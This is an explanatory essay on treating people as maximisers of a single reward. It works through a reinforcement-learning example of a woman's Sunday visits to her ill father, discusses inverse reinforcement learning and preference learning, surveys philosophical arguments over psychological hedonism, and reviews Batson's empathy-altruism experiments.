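# Modelling people as maximisers of a single reward, and what this means for learning human values

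## What it means to say that people pursue one reward

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns, by trial and error, to collect as much as it can of a numerical score called its reward. Researchers who want machines to learn what people want often treat a person in the same way, as an agent who maximises some reward, and try to work out what that reward is from the person's choices. This resembles an older idea in philosophy, psychological hedonism, which holds that everyone ultimately seeks only their own pleasure and the avoidance of pain. The two ideas are easily confused because "reward" can mean a pleasant feeling, a signal in the brain, a number in a model, or whatever a person is after, and a claim that is true under one meaning may be false under another.

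An example helps to distinguish them. Nora visits her ill father every Sunday. She does not enjoy the visits. She loves hiking and could only go on Sundays, but she gives it up to see him.

### Nora's Sundays in numbers

Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sets out the standard vocabulary for a case like this. A state is the situation the agent is in, and an action is what the agent does there. Suppose that all that matters about each Sunday is whether Nora's father is settled or lonely, and that Nora can either visit or hike. He will be settled next Sunday if she visits and lonely if she hikes. A policy is a rule for what the agent does in each state, such as "visit whether he is settled or lonely".

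A reward function gives a number to each state and action, read as how good it is in itself at that moment. Here is an invented one for Nora. A settled father counts for 2 and a lonely one for −3. An afternoon's visit counts for −1, since she does not enjoy it, and an afternoon's hike for 2. Adding these up gives four cases:

| Father this Sunday | Nora's action | Reward now | Father next Sunday |
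|---|---|---|---|
| settled | visit | 1 | settled |
| settled | hike | 4 | lonely |
| lonely | visit | −4 | settled |
| lonely | hike | −1 | lonely |

On any single Sunday, hiking brings a reward 3 higher than visiting. To make sense of Nora's choice, we need to look beyond one Sunday to the return, which is the sum of all rewards from now on, with later ones shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1.

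G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

If γ = 0.9 and Nora's father is settled today, always visiting gives her a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Always hiking gives her 4 today and −1 on every later Sunday, for a return of −5. Murphy interprets a γ of 0.9 as assuming a one-in-ten chance, at every step, that the process ends there, which suits this case. With γ = 0, Nora would consider only this afternoon and go hiking. In this model, visiting becomes the better policy once γ exceeds 0.6.

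State value is the total reward expected from a state onwards under a given policy, with the same discounting. If Nora always visits, the state value of "settled" is 10 and that of "lonely" is 5 (a reward of −4 now, plus 0.9 × 10). An action with a low reward can lead to a state with a high value. Visiting a lonely father has the worst reward in the table, but it is still the right choice because it leads to a state with a value of 10. Hiking once more before going back to visiting would yield 3.5 instead of 5.

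In economics, a utility function represents only how a person ranks options, not their feelings or brain signals. If Nora prefers a life of Sunday visits to a life of Sunday hikes, utilities of 10 and −5 represent that preference. So do 27 and −3, which come from doubling the first pair and adding 7. De Font-Reaulx (2025) points out in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* that such numbers represent that a person ranks A above B, but not whether the person wants A for the sake of something else. Nora's utilities could be 10 and −5 whether she visits for her father's sake or to stay in his will.

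Abel and Ho (2026) argue much the same about rewards in *The syntax and semantics of goals*. A reward of "7", they say, means nothing until someone connects it to preferences between ways of behaving. So we shouldn't read the table as a record of Nora's feelings. The −1 for a visit might stand for boredom, but the 2 for a settled father may simply reflect that she cares how he is, rather than anything she feels. Some theories of motivation do treat reward as something in the head. On what de Font-Reaulx calls the modern orthodox account, people evaluate experiences as positive or negative and then use those evaluations to estimate the long-run value of outcomes. Even on that account, de Font-Reaulx considers it empirically implausible that the basic evaluation is pleasure or pain, but mentions this only in passing and leaves the argument to others.

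### Five claims about Nora

Someone who says that Nora "pursues one reward" could mean any of the following.

1. Nora's only ultimate aim is her own pleasure.
2. Nora's brain learns from one numerical signal.
3. One can describe Nora's goals as maximising one number.
4. Because reward trained Nora, reward is what she aims at.
5. An observer can recover Nora's reward from her behaviour, and that reward states her values.

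The claim about pleasure is called psychological hedonism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism* (2004) defines the main version as the view that only pleasure or pain motivates us, and counts Jeremy Bentham among those who held it. The view concerns ultimate desires, which are for things as ends in themselves, and allows any number of instrumental desires, which are for things as means. Nora's dislike of the visits therefore does not refute it. A hedonist will suggest that guilt would spoil the hike, making two dull hours the less unpleasant option. May (2011) gives a similar case in *Psychological Egoism*, in which Pam risks her life to save Jim from a burning office building. The psychological egoist, who holds that every ultimate desire is for one's own benefit of whatever sort, replies that Pam was after a benefit for herself, whether she knew it or not.

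The claim about the brain is that it keeps estimates of how well things will go, and that a single signal corrects them whenever events turn out better or worse than predicted. On this reading, over the years the corrections in Nora's brain have come to favour visiting. Machine learning uses a similar idea. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that models of trial-and-error learning in animals and humans inspired the algorithms. But Nora could have such a signal without knowing about it or wanting more of it.

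The claim about description doesn't require anything to go on inside Nora. Reinforcement learning researchers call a general form of it the reward hypothesis, which comes from Richard Sutton. The hypothesis is that we can think of whatever we mean by goals and purposes as maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) makes this precise by treating a goal as a set of preferences between possible courses of events. The preferences may belong to the agent or to a designer who wants the agent to serve them. *Reward is enough* (Silver and colleagues, 2021) applies a related idea to animals, and suggests that we may understand a squirrel's behaviour as maximising a cumulative reward such as satiation. However, *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists the reward hypothesis among three implicit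 assumptions that researchers should relax. The table above already describes Nora in terms of a single reward, and there is nothing selfish about the description, since she would go hiking if her father were left out of it.

The claim about training concerns what Nora is pursuing when she visits her father. Suppose she became a person who visits because her parents praised her, as a child, for being kind to ill relatives. According to the claim, she is still pursuing the praise, or whatever the praise triggered in her. If so, she should be just as happy with a substitute that delivered the same reward, even if it left her father alone on Sundays.

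The last claim has two parts. First, an observer who has watched Nora for a hundred Sundays infers that visiting carries more reward than hiking. That inference is already shaky, because a reward of 1 for every visit and 0 for every hike, regardless of her father's state, predicts her Sundays exactly as well as the table does. Second, the observer takes this result as a statement of what Nora values. If "reward" means enjoyment to the observer, they will wrongly conclude that Nora enjoys visiting a sickroom more than hiking. If they settle on a reward of 1 for every visit, their account of why she goes will leave out her father's state.

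People can and do accept some of these claims while rejecting others. A hedonist may doubt that there is any one number to maximise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's discussion of motivational hedonism includes the objection that "pleasure minus pain" needs a common measure and that no such measure is available. The hedonist can answer that people are moved by what they take to be most pleasant, without insisting that maximising the balance ultimately makes sense. Hedonism could also be true even if an observer cannot read people's rewards straight off their behaviour. The same discussion describes a man who steps under a shower that he believes is pleasantly warm but is in fact scalding. He may well have been seeking only pleasure, but an observer using this method would conclude that he likes being scalded.

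A person's aim can differ from the reward that trained it, as in a case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's discussion of psychological egoism. A soldier wants to save others, but he would never have come to want this if saving others had not been connected with his own welfare in the past. His desire is still to save others. To rule out such cases, the egoist would have to show that desires of this sort fade soon after their link to a person's own welfare breaks, and the entry concludes that evidence for this has not been forthcoming. Someone who thinks of Nora in the same way can accept that one signal shaped all her habits and still deny that she visits for the sake of the signal.

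One can also model a person as maximising a single reward without learning what that reward is. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) model an expert as maximising an unknown reward. Their algorithm produces a policy that does nearly as well as the expert, measured by the expert's own reward, but they note that it may never recover the reward itself. That may be enough for a machine that only has to drive, but it is not enough for one meant to learn Nora's values.

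### Why researchers hoped to learn values this way

Inverse reinforcement learning reverses the calculation in the table. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for a policy with a high return. The inverse problem starts from behaviour and looks for a reward function that would make the behaviour a good policy. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, had two uses in mind: teaching a machine a skill from demonstrations, and finding out which reward a natural system is optimising. The method was attractive partly because people are bad at writing rewards down. Chess is easy (1 for a win, −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw), but driving, the example Abbeel and Ng give, means trading off many things at once, and few drivers could say how much weight they give each one. A machine could copy the driver's policy instead, but *A Survey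 of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) credits Stuart Russell with the point that even a slight change in the environment can make a copied policy useless, while the reward function should still apply. Suppose that Nora's father moves to a nursing home that admits visitors only on Saturdays. A machine that had copied "visit on Sundays" would send her on a day when she couldn't see him, while one that had learned how much she minds his being lonely would send her on Saturday. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) restates this hope but adds that more than one reward function fits the same optimal policy, so the learned one may not transfer.

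The method works at scale on some tasks. Rawat and Rust describe what they believe to be its largest published real-world application, in which researchers fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips. The fitted function captured how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and the route recommendations built on it improved global route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. Other researchers have wanted to learn the reward function for its own sake, and Ramachandran and Amir (2007) give eliciting someone's preferences as an example. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* makes it the core of a definition of value alignment, in which a human and a robot both receive reward according to the human's reward function, but the robot does not know at the start what that function is. Learning a person's values in this sense is harder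 than learning how they choose routes. A driver reveals a taste for scenery many times a week, but, as de Font-Reaulx observes, people care about a great many outcomes towards which they never get the chance to show any attitude.

Preference learning requires less of the person than demonstration does. The person compares options, such as two recordings of a robot at work, and the method fits a reward function to the comparisons. Reinforcement learning then trains a policy on that reward function. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, describe this as separating what to achieve from how to achieve it. Their optimism rests on an explicit assumption that, for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. Most people can tell a well-scrambled egg from a bad one, even if they can't program a robot arm to scramble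 eggs or physically guide it through the job. If the assumption holds, a person can train a machine to do things that the person cannot do, which demonstrations rarely allow. Leike and colleagues acknowledge exceptions, such as yes-or-no questions, where checking a bare answer may be no easier than finding it, and they do not promise that the programme will succeed. The approach has since become a standard part of training language models, where it is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

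To treat people's choices as evidence about a reward, both methods need a choice model, which is an assumed link between what a person wants and what they do. The usual choice model is Boltzmann rationality, which assumes that people choose better options more often than worse ones and make fewer errors as the gap in reward grows.

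## Psychological hedonism and the arguments over it

Psychological hedonism is a claim about how a person's desires depend on one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* gives the example of someone who wants an espresso and believes that the best place to get one is the bar on Main Street. Together these produce a new desire, to go to the bar, which may combine with another belief to produce a third. Desires that such reasoning produces or sustains are instrumental. Not all desires can be instrumental, because the chain would then be circular or endless, so some must have another source, and these are called ultimate desires.

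May calls a desire egoistic if it concerns what the person takes to be their own benefit and nobody else's, and altruistic if it concerns the benefit of at least one other person. The classification depends on how the person with the desire sees the situation. Suppose John sees a man whose hair is on fire and wants to help him, not realising he is looking into a mirror. If John wants this for its own sake, the desire is altruistic, even though the burning hair is his own. Egoistic desires need not be selfish. A desire for a well-earned nap that inconveniences nobody is egoistic, but few people would call it selfish.

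Psychological egoism holds that every ultimate desire is self-interested, whereas its usual rival, psychological altruism, holds only that some ultimate desires are altruistic. Egoism is therefore much easier to refute, because a single ultimate desire that isn't self-interested is enough, even if it isn't altruistic either. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a madman who wants chimpanzees to hold a tea party in the cathedral. He doesn't want it for the fun of watching, and might even arrange in his will for it to happen after his death. His desire is neither egoistic nor altruistic, because the party has nothing to do with anyone's well-being. If such a person exists, egoism is false, although altruism might be false too. More ordinary desires that may be neither egoistic nor altruistic include wanting great works of art to survive, wanting to do one's duty, and wanting revenge.

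The philosophers Stephen Stich, John Doris and Erica Roedder think that some desires can't easily be classified as egoistic or altruistic, and conclude that egoism and altruism are both somewhat vague. For example, Nora may want to be the one who keeps her father company, which is different from wanting him to have company.

Psychological hedonism is the form of egoism that says people are ultimately motivated only by their own pleasure and the avoidance of their own pain. Its most famous statement opens Jeremy Bentham's *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), which places mankind under "two sovereign masters, pain and pleasure". According to Bentham, they show us what we ought to do and also determine what we shall do. A hedonist about motivation doesn't need to claim that they determine what we do, since people sometimes fail, through weakness of will, to do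 what they are most motivated to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on hedonism therefore examines only the weaker claim about motivation.

Hedonists can also accept that people are sincere about their motives. In *Of Self-love*, Hume distinguished the view that friendship and public spirit are a fraud from the view that sincere friendship is itself a form of self-love, in which we seek our own gratification without knowing it. The second view is the serious one, and Nora's honest report that she visits for her father's sake does not refute it.

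### Satisfying a desire and feeling satisfied

Bentham offered little argument for his opening claim. One argument that tempts many people starts from something nobody denies:

1. Whenever I act, I act on my own desires.
2. So whenever I act, I am trying to satisfy my own desires.
3. So whenever I act, I am seeking my own satisfaction.
4. So whenever I act, I am acting for my own benefit.

The third line does not follow from the second, because it is about a feeling of contentment and neither earlier line mentions a feeling. Williams distinguished wanting one's desire to be satisfied from wanting one's own satisfaction. In the sense the second line needs, a desire is satisfied when the thing desired comes about. The madman's desire is therefore satisfied when the chimpanzees sit down to tea, even though he is dead by then and feels nothing.

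The fact that my desires are mine doesn't support psychological hedonism. As the philosopher C. D. Broad put it, every impulse belongs to a self, but it doesn't follow that every impulse aims at that self's happiness. In *Psychological Egoism*, Feinberg (1978) argues that "I act on my own motives" is true by definition, so we can't logically infer from it what those motives aim at.

An egoist could call every desire self-interested. The eighteenth-century bishop Joseph Butler anticipated this, and conceded in *Upon the Love of Our Neighbour* that on this way of speaking no creature could act from anything but self-love. But we would then need new words for the difference between a man who coolly calculates his advantage and one who ruins himself for the sake of a friend, or of revenge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egoism* (2002) illustrates the problem with two soldiers. One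 throws himself on a grenade to save his comrades, and the other pushes a comrade onto it to save himself. Both do what they most want to do, so the redefinition makes them equally selfish. It makes egoism true only by abandoning the theory's original claim about people.

To say that Nora visits "for the reward", because her visits maximise a number in a model, is to make the same slip.

### One motive is simpler than many

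Hedonism is attractive as a theory because it explains everything anyone does in the same way. On this view, people return lost wallets to avoid feeling guilty, thank their hosts to avoid disapproval, and work hard to enjoy the boss's favour. If a single motive can account for all of this, there seems to be no reason to suppose that there are more.

Simplicity is a reason to prefer psychological hedonism only if it does as well as rival theories in other respects, and simplicity cannot show that it does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also points out that the same argument could support other single-motive theories, since one could describe every action as an attempt to survive or to improve oneself.

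Hume blamed hedonism's appeal on a "love of simplicity" that had misled philosophers before, and he disputed that hedonism was simpler. He argued that everyone has to admit that some desires come before pleasure. We want food because we are hungry, and then enjoy eating it. A person without vanity takes no pleasure in praise, and a person who isn't angry takes none in an enemy's punishment. Since we already want some things directly, and not for the pleasure they bring, Hume saw no difficulty in supposing that we care about a friend in the same way. The hedonist needs an additional explanation of why concern for others works differently from hunger.

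Hume also thought that the simplest and most obvious explanation of a passion is usually the right one, whereas physical causes often turn out to be obscure. He compared deriving a person's grief from elaborate calculations of self-interest to supposing that the tiny wheels and springs of a watch could move a loaded wagon. He granted that people hide motives from themselves, as when a man who has lost a friend and patron flatters himself that his grief is entirely generous, but he denied that a motive ever escapes notice because it is too intricate.

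This argument works well against far-fetched hedonist explanations but less well against plain ones. For example, "She would feel guilty if she didn't go" is a simple explanation of why Nora visits her father, and people often explain their own actions this way.

### Carrots and sticks

Another argument for psychological hedonism appeals to how children are raised. Parents use treats, praise and punishments to teach them to share and to be polite, and Bentham's picture seems to explain why this works. As Feinberg reconstructs the argument, people acquire concern for others only through reward and punishment, so their concern remains a means of gaining rewards and avoiding punishments.

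The premise that everyone has to learn concern for others through sanctions is doubtful. Parents do sometimes need sanctions, but that doesn't show that children never care about anyone without them. May cites experiments by Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello (2007) in which children as young as 14 months spontaneously helped a person who seemed to need it. It is hard to believe that they had already learned that helping would benefit them. An egoist can reply that children might be born believing this, so the finding doesn't prove that the help was altruistic, but it does undermine the argument that relied on the premise.

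The step to the conclusion is even weaker, because what causes a desire need not be what the desire is for. People may have come to want water because ancestors who felt thirst left more descendants, but a thirsty person wants water, not descendants. Feinberg accepts that reward and punishment are probably indispensable in raising children, but thinks the training has succeeded only when the child does the right thing because it is right. A child who has learned only that good behaviour is rewarded has no reason to behave well when nobody will find out.

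The philosopher Michael Slote offered a better version in 1964, drawing on behaviourist theories of learning associated with B. F. Skinner. Under these theories, people start with a few unlearned drives, such as hunger, thirst, sleep and sex. All other motives develop from these drives through reinforcement and never become independent of them. If a person's desire to help others lost every primary reward that had supported it, the desire would eventually die out. Slote took this to mean that the desire had been instrumental all along.

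This theory could be tested, and Slote claimed only that there was "at least some reason" to think it might be true. Psychologists have since abandoned behaviourism as a general account of learning, and Slote appears to have dropped egoism in later work.

Even if the prediction had come true, it would not have proved that the desire to help was instrumental. On the definition given with the espresso example, an instrumental desire depends on a belief that satisfying it will lead to something else one wants. A desire could fade without its usual rewards even though the person never thought of it as a way to get them, much as a plant dies without water but does not grow in order to be watered. The fading would still be evidence for egoism, since a desire that people hold only as a means should also fade once satisfying it stops bringing the reward.

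The philosophers Gualtiero Piccinini and Armin Schulz discuss this intermediate case, in which rewards have taught a person to want others to do well for its own sake. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on altruism, they hold that this desire has an egoistic "taint" but still count it as altruistic, of a kind they call non-classical. Hedonism, as a claim about what people ultimately want, is false of such a person, even though rewards produced the desire.

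The cynic argues that people may always be deceiving themselves when their motives seem unselfish. They often deceive themselves about their motives, and a desire to look good, or to feel good about oneself, can pass for a sense of duty. Feinberg finds no logical mistake in this argument, but he thinks it lacks evidence, because showing that some apparent kindness is self-serving doesn't show that all of it is.

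### Butler's stone

Hedonists often point out that people feel pleased when they get what they want, and infer that the pleasure was what they wanted. Butler's best-known argument against this is that the pleasure depends on a desire for something else, so pleasure cannot be all that we desire. For example, we enjoy eating food more than swallowing a stone only because we already have an appetite for food and none for stones.

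Feinberg applies this to a story about Abraham Lincoln, who is said to have argued that all men are selfish and then, just afterwards, stopped a coach to save some piglets from drowning. When his companion asked where the selfishness came in, Lincoln replied that he would have had no peace of mind all day if he had left them. Feinberg argues that leaving the piglets would not have troubled Lincoln unless he already cared about them.

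The philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson, who gave the argument the name "Butler's stone", showed what it leaves out. Butler's premises support this causal chain, in which each arrow means "caused":

Desire for food → Eating → Pleasure

A hedonist can accept all of it and add a link at the front:

Ultimate desire for pleasure → Desire for food → Eating → Pleasure

We can't tell from the pleasure of eating whether the desire for food was ultimate. Sober (1992) objects that Butler's premises concern what people want, while hedonism is a claim about why they want it. Repairing the argument by insisting that the pleasure depends on an *ultimate* desire for food would assume what the hedonist denies. Feinberg makes the same assumption about Lincoln when he says that Lincoln must have cared about the pigs for their own sake.

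The argument may be stronger when "pleasure" means the satisfaction of getting what one wants. Feinberg claims that a person who desired only satisfaction would be caught in a regress, wanting the satisfaction of a desire for the satisfaction of a desire, and so on. The hedonist can stop the regress by allowing that people want food or fame as a means to satisfaction. But then a person wants fame because getting it will be satisfying, and getting it will be satisfying only because the person wants it, which is an odd way for a desire to begin.

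Pleasant and painful sensations avoid the difficulty, since a hot bath can feel good to someone who had no prior wish for one. Feinberg thinks it is plainly false that people act only for the sake of such sensations, and offers Christian martyrs who faced the lions as a counterexample. A hedonist has a better answer if the distress of seeing someone suffer works like bodily pain. The distress would then not depend on any prior concern for the sufferer, and Lincoln could have saved the pigs to relieve his own distress.

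*Butler's Stone* (Tilley, 2018) rejects two possible replies to Sober but argues that the stone does something more limited, which is to block the popular inference that people desire pleasure because they feel it when they succeed. William James compared that mistake to concluding that an ocean liner sails in order to burn coal because it burns coal throughout its voyage.

### The unhappy hedonist

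Butler also observed that people who focus too closely on their own interest tend to miss the enjoyments within reach, which is now known as the paradox of hedonism. Feinberg imagines Jones, who wants only to be happy but is unlikely to succeed because he cares nothing for science, scenery, art, sport, conversation or other people's misery.

If this is right, Jones's outlook is bad advice. But psychological hedonism is a claim about what people ultimately want, not advice, and people can want something in a way that stops them from getting it. If everyone's ultimate motives were like Jones's, many people would be disappointed, but psychological hedonism would still be true.

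Feinberg also argues that some people are happy, and that if happiness requires wanting things other than happiness for their own sakes, those people must want such things. The conclusion follows, but the premise about what happiness requires is a strong one. A hedonist may reply that Jones's mistake was to take up no hobbies, and that someone who took up sailing purely for pleasure might come to enjoy it very much. To rule this out, we would have to know that absorption in sailing always involves an ultimate desire to sail, which is again the point in dispute.

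### Whether anything could count against hedonism

Psychological hedonists answer apparent counterexamples by proposing a motive of gaining pleasure or avoiding pain. They say that a soldier who throws himself on a grenade wanted to escape a lifetime of guilt, or hoped for a half-second of heroic pleasure. Hume asked what interest a mother could have who ruins her health nursing a sick child and then dies of grief when the child's death frees her from the work. A hedonist will find a self-interested motive for her too. Feinberg suspected that egoists wouldn't accept any conceivable behaviour as evidence against their theory, in which case the theory isn't empirical.

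May gives three answers to the objection that egoism is unfalsifiable. First, philosophers of science dispute whether a respectable theory must be falsifiable, and an unfalsifiable theory might still be true. Second, altruism allows both egoistic and altruistic motives, so it can accommodate any behaviour at least as easily as egoism can. Third, an ultimate desire that is not egoistic would refute egoism. Such a desire may be hard to detect, but that is a different problem from unfalsifiability.

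The last answer seems right about the thesis, but it doesn't excuse inventing a new pleasure whenever an old one fails to explain a choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone choosing between a wrestling session that will probably hurt their knees and an evening at home with linguine. A hedonist can describe either choice as a pursuit of pleasure. That description becomes testable only when the hedonist names the pleasure in advance and says what the person would do if they could get it another way.

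Common sense cannot settle whether psychological hedonism is true. As Hume said, hedonists have to explain why people appear to care about many things besides their own pleasure. But psychologists broadly agree that introspection is an unreliable guide to many of our motives, and some people who introspect report finding only self-interest.

### What natural selection would favour

Sober and Wilson tried to get further with evolution. Their argument, in *Unto Others* (1998), has nothing to do with "selfish" genes, since a gene can spread by making its bearer care about others. They ask instead which motives would best get parents to look after their children. A hedonistic parent helps by way of a belief:

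Ultimate desire for pleasure → Belief that helping brings the most pleasure → Desire to help

Another parent might have an ultimate desire to help, alongside ultimate desires for pleasure. Sober and Wilson compare the two designs on whether the necessary genes were available, how much energy they use, and how reliably they produce care. They find no difference on the first two, but argue that the hedonistic design is less reliable because it can fail in more ways. The child's distress may not pain the parent, just as bodily injuries sometimes don't hurt. The pain may be too weak, or the parent may believe that something other than helping will relieve it better.

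Which mechanism produces more care depends on how reliable each one is, as some invented numbers show. Suppose that each of those three links works 95 per cent of the time. The hedonistic parent then helps about 86 per cent of the time (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95). A direct desire to help has only one link, but it produces less care if it outweighs the parent's other desires only 80 per cent of the time. A parent with both mechanisms does best, helping about 97 per cent of the time, provided that the mechanisms fail independently.

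The objections concern these quantities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on egoism, which credits many of them to Stich, Doris and Roedder, notes that nobody has estimated how strong the direct desire would be. Natural selection also does not always supply a back-up. People have only one liver, for example. And it often works through feelings, as when fear, rather than the mere belief that there is danger, makes someone run. Stich, Doris and Roedder (2010), in *Altruism*, conclude that neither side has made a convincing case from evolution, but are more hopeful about social psychology. Stich, in *Evolution, altruism and cognitive architecture*, also finds none of Sober and Wilson's arguments convincing, but thinks the strongest raises deep questions about what each side assumes about the structure of the mind.

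### Why the question needs experiments

None of these arguments for hedonism is good, but none of the objections disproves it. The arguments from ownership and from pleasure at success are fallacies, and those from simplicity and upbringing are far too weak to support a claim about every ultimate desire. The strongest objections are the apparent counterexamples, because hedonists must show that their retellings of these cases are true and not just possible.

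One could fall back on a weaker view, which the philosopher Gregory Kavka called predominant egoism. On this view, people do act unselfishly, but rarely, and mostly when the sacrifice is small and the gain to others large, or for friends, family and favourite causes. This is much more plausible, but it gives up the claim that people have only one kind of ultimate aim. Nora's visits to her father are among the exceptions it allows, since he is family.

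To go further, we have to separate outcomes that usually occur together. When Nora visits, her father has company and she avoids feeling guilty, so her behaviour fits either aim. If she ultimately wants to avoid guilt, she should be willing to skip the visit whenever she has an easier way to avoid it. Ultimately wanting her father to have company would give her no such reason to skip it. The psychologist Daniel Batson built experiments on this principle, and the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine thought experiment separates pleasant experiences from the reality they seem to show. Feinberg, who had little patience with people who defended egoism without empirical evidence, agreed that philosophers would have no business quibbling with carefully gathered evidence of this sort.

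Such evidence is hard to gather because people's actions depend on their beliefs as well as their desires. If Nora is convinced that only a visit will stop her guilt, a hedonist and an altruist will both predict that she visits, even if an experimenter offers her other remedies.

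## Experiments on whether people act only for their own pleasure

Over four decades, Batson and his colleagues tested possible egoistic motives for helping one at a time, by checking whether people still helped when they had an easier way to satisfy the motive. They focused on help that follows empathy, which Batson defines as feeling sympathetic, compassionate or tender towards someone who is suffering. He distinguishes empathy from personal distress, which is feeling upset or alarmed oneself. In *Evidence for Altruism*, Batson and Shaw (1991) defend the empathy-altruism hypothesis, according to which empathy gives people an ultimate desire to benefit the person they feel it for.

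People who feel more empathy tend to help more. Nancy Eisenberg and Paul Miller found this in a 1987 meta-analysis of studies that measured empathy in several ways. But a hedonist can accept the finding. Perhaps watching someone suffer hurts more when we sympathise with them, so we have more to gain by ending their suffering.

### Taking shocks for Elaine

In the best-known experiment, which Batson and four colleagues published in 1981, 44 female students watched a video of another student, Elaine, who appeared to receive electric shocks at random intervals while attempting a task. The students believed the video was live, but it was a recording and Elaine was acting. After the second trial, Elaine said that a childhood trauma had left her unusually sensitive to mild shocks, and an assistant suggested that the student watching might take her place.

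People tend to feel more empathy for those who resemble them, so the researchers varied empathy by changing how similar Elaine seemed to each student. Each student read a questionnaire about values and interests, supposedly filled in by Elaine, which either closely matched the student's own earlier answers or differed sharply from them. To vary how easy it was to leave, the researchers told half the students that if they declined to help they could go, and the other half that if they declined they would have to watch eight more trials.

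A student who wants only to relieve her own distress should leave when leaving is easy, and help when she would otherwise have to keep watching Elaine suffer. A student who ultimately wants Elaine to stop suffering gains nothing by leaving. The two accounts therefore make different predictions about students who feel a lot of empathy and can easily leave. Their predictions match for students with little empathy, because Batson also expects those students to act mainly on personal distress.

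| Empathy | Leaving | Expected helping if students want only relief | Expected helping if empathy is altruistic | Share who helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | easy | low | low | 18% |
| low | hard | high | high | 64% |
| high | easy | low | high | 91% |
| high | hard | high | high | 82% |

Most of the students with little empathy left if they could, as a hedonist would expect, so leaving was tempting. But ten of the eleven students who felt a lot of empathy and were free to leave offered to take the shocks.

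Groups of eleven are small, but Batson's team ran six experiments of this kind, with two different people in need and two ways of making it easy to leave. The pattern appeared in all but one, in which the researchers told students that the shocks would be "clearly painful but not harmful". Even students who felt considerable empathy then helped less if they could easily leave. This shows that their desire to help had a low limit, but it doesn't contradict the empathy-altruism hypothesis, since someone can want Elaine to be spared for her own sake and want even more to avoid severe pain.

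A more serious problem with the design is that leaving the room stops a student from seeing Elaine but may not stop the student from thinking about her. If students who feel a lot of empathy expect the memory to trouble them, helping is the only way to get relief, so they would help whether or not they could leave, even if they acted only for their own pleasure. Eric Stocks and colleagues (2009) tested this by telling some participants that a memory-training procedure they were about to undergo would delete what they had just learned about a person in need. Others expected the procedure to preserve the memory. Empathy was still associated with helping among those who expected to forget.

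### Blame, guilt and pride

People might also help because they fear what others will think of them if they don't. To explain why empathy increases helping, the egoist has to assume that people expect more blame for ignoring someone they sympathise with. Jim Fultz, Batson and colleagues (1986) tested this with notes from "Janet Arnold", a lonely first-year student who hoped to find a friend. They asked some students to imagine how Janet felt and others to read objectively, paying attention to how she got her message across. Each student then received an unexpected invitation to join a study of long-term relationships, which would involve meeting Janet.

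For half of the students, the researchers made refusal as private as they could. The notes and the reply went in sealed envelopes, and Janet would never learn of the invitation if the student declined it. The other students understood that the experimenter would read everything and that Janet would hear of a refusal. Both in private and in public, students who had imagined Janet's feelings offered her more time than those who had read objectively. *The Role of Sympathy and Altruistic Personality Traits in Helping* describes a related experiment in which half the participants faced a fake lie detector, a common way to discourage self-flattering answers. People with a more sympathetic disposition helped more, and concern about others' opinions did not fully account for this.

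People who refuse in private can still feel guilty, and hedonists usually explain Nora's visits as a way to avoid guilt. Batson therefore gave people an excuse to refuse by letting them believe that few others had volunteered, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on egoism describes. This should have made refusing feel less shameful, but people with high empathy helped as much as before. To test whether people help in order to feel proud of themselves, he looked at their mood when the need disappeared without their doing anything. If they wanted the pride, they should have been disappointed to lose their chance to help. Instead, the mood of people with high empathy depended on whether the other person still needed help, not on who had provided it.

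The test for guilt is the less convincing of the two, because an excuse that eases an indifferent person's guilt may not ease a sympathetic person's. If Nora learned that most people in her town rarely visit their parents, she might still feel just as guilty about not visiting hers.

### Repairing one's mood

The psychologist Robert Cialdini proposed that empathy makes people sad, and that they help because helping cheers them up. This motive remains after a person has left the room, unlike the desire to stop watching. In 1987 he and his colleagues gave students a placebo and told some of them that it would keep their mood from changing for a while, whatever they did. These students were less willing to help even when they felt a lot of empathy, as Cialdini had predicted.

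Batson's group replied in 1989 with a different way of making help useless for repairing one's mood. They told some students that an upcoming experience would cheer them up whether or not they helped. Among students with high empathy, those who were told this helped as often as those who were not. The two results are hard to reconcile if mood repair is the whole explanation.

John Dovidio and colleagues (1990) tested whether people who feel empathy help only for the lift that comes from doing a good deed. Participants read about a young woman with two problems, and the researchers directed their empathy towards one of these. People who felt empathy were more likely to help her, but only with that problem. If they had wanted only the lift, helping with either problem should have given it to them.

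### Feeling at one with another person

Cialdini and his colleagues offered a different explanation in 1997. They suggested that when we feel close to someone, we include that person in our sense of who we are, so in helping them we are in a way helping ourselves. This would also explain why students helped an Elaine who resembled them. To measure this "oneness", the researchers asked participants which of seven pairs of circles, overlapping to different degrees, best represented their relationship with the person in need. They also asked how far participants would use "we" to describe the two of them. In three studies, oneness predicted helping, and empathy added nothing to the prediction once the analysis took oneness into account.

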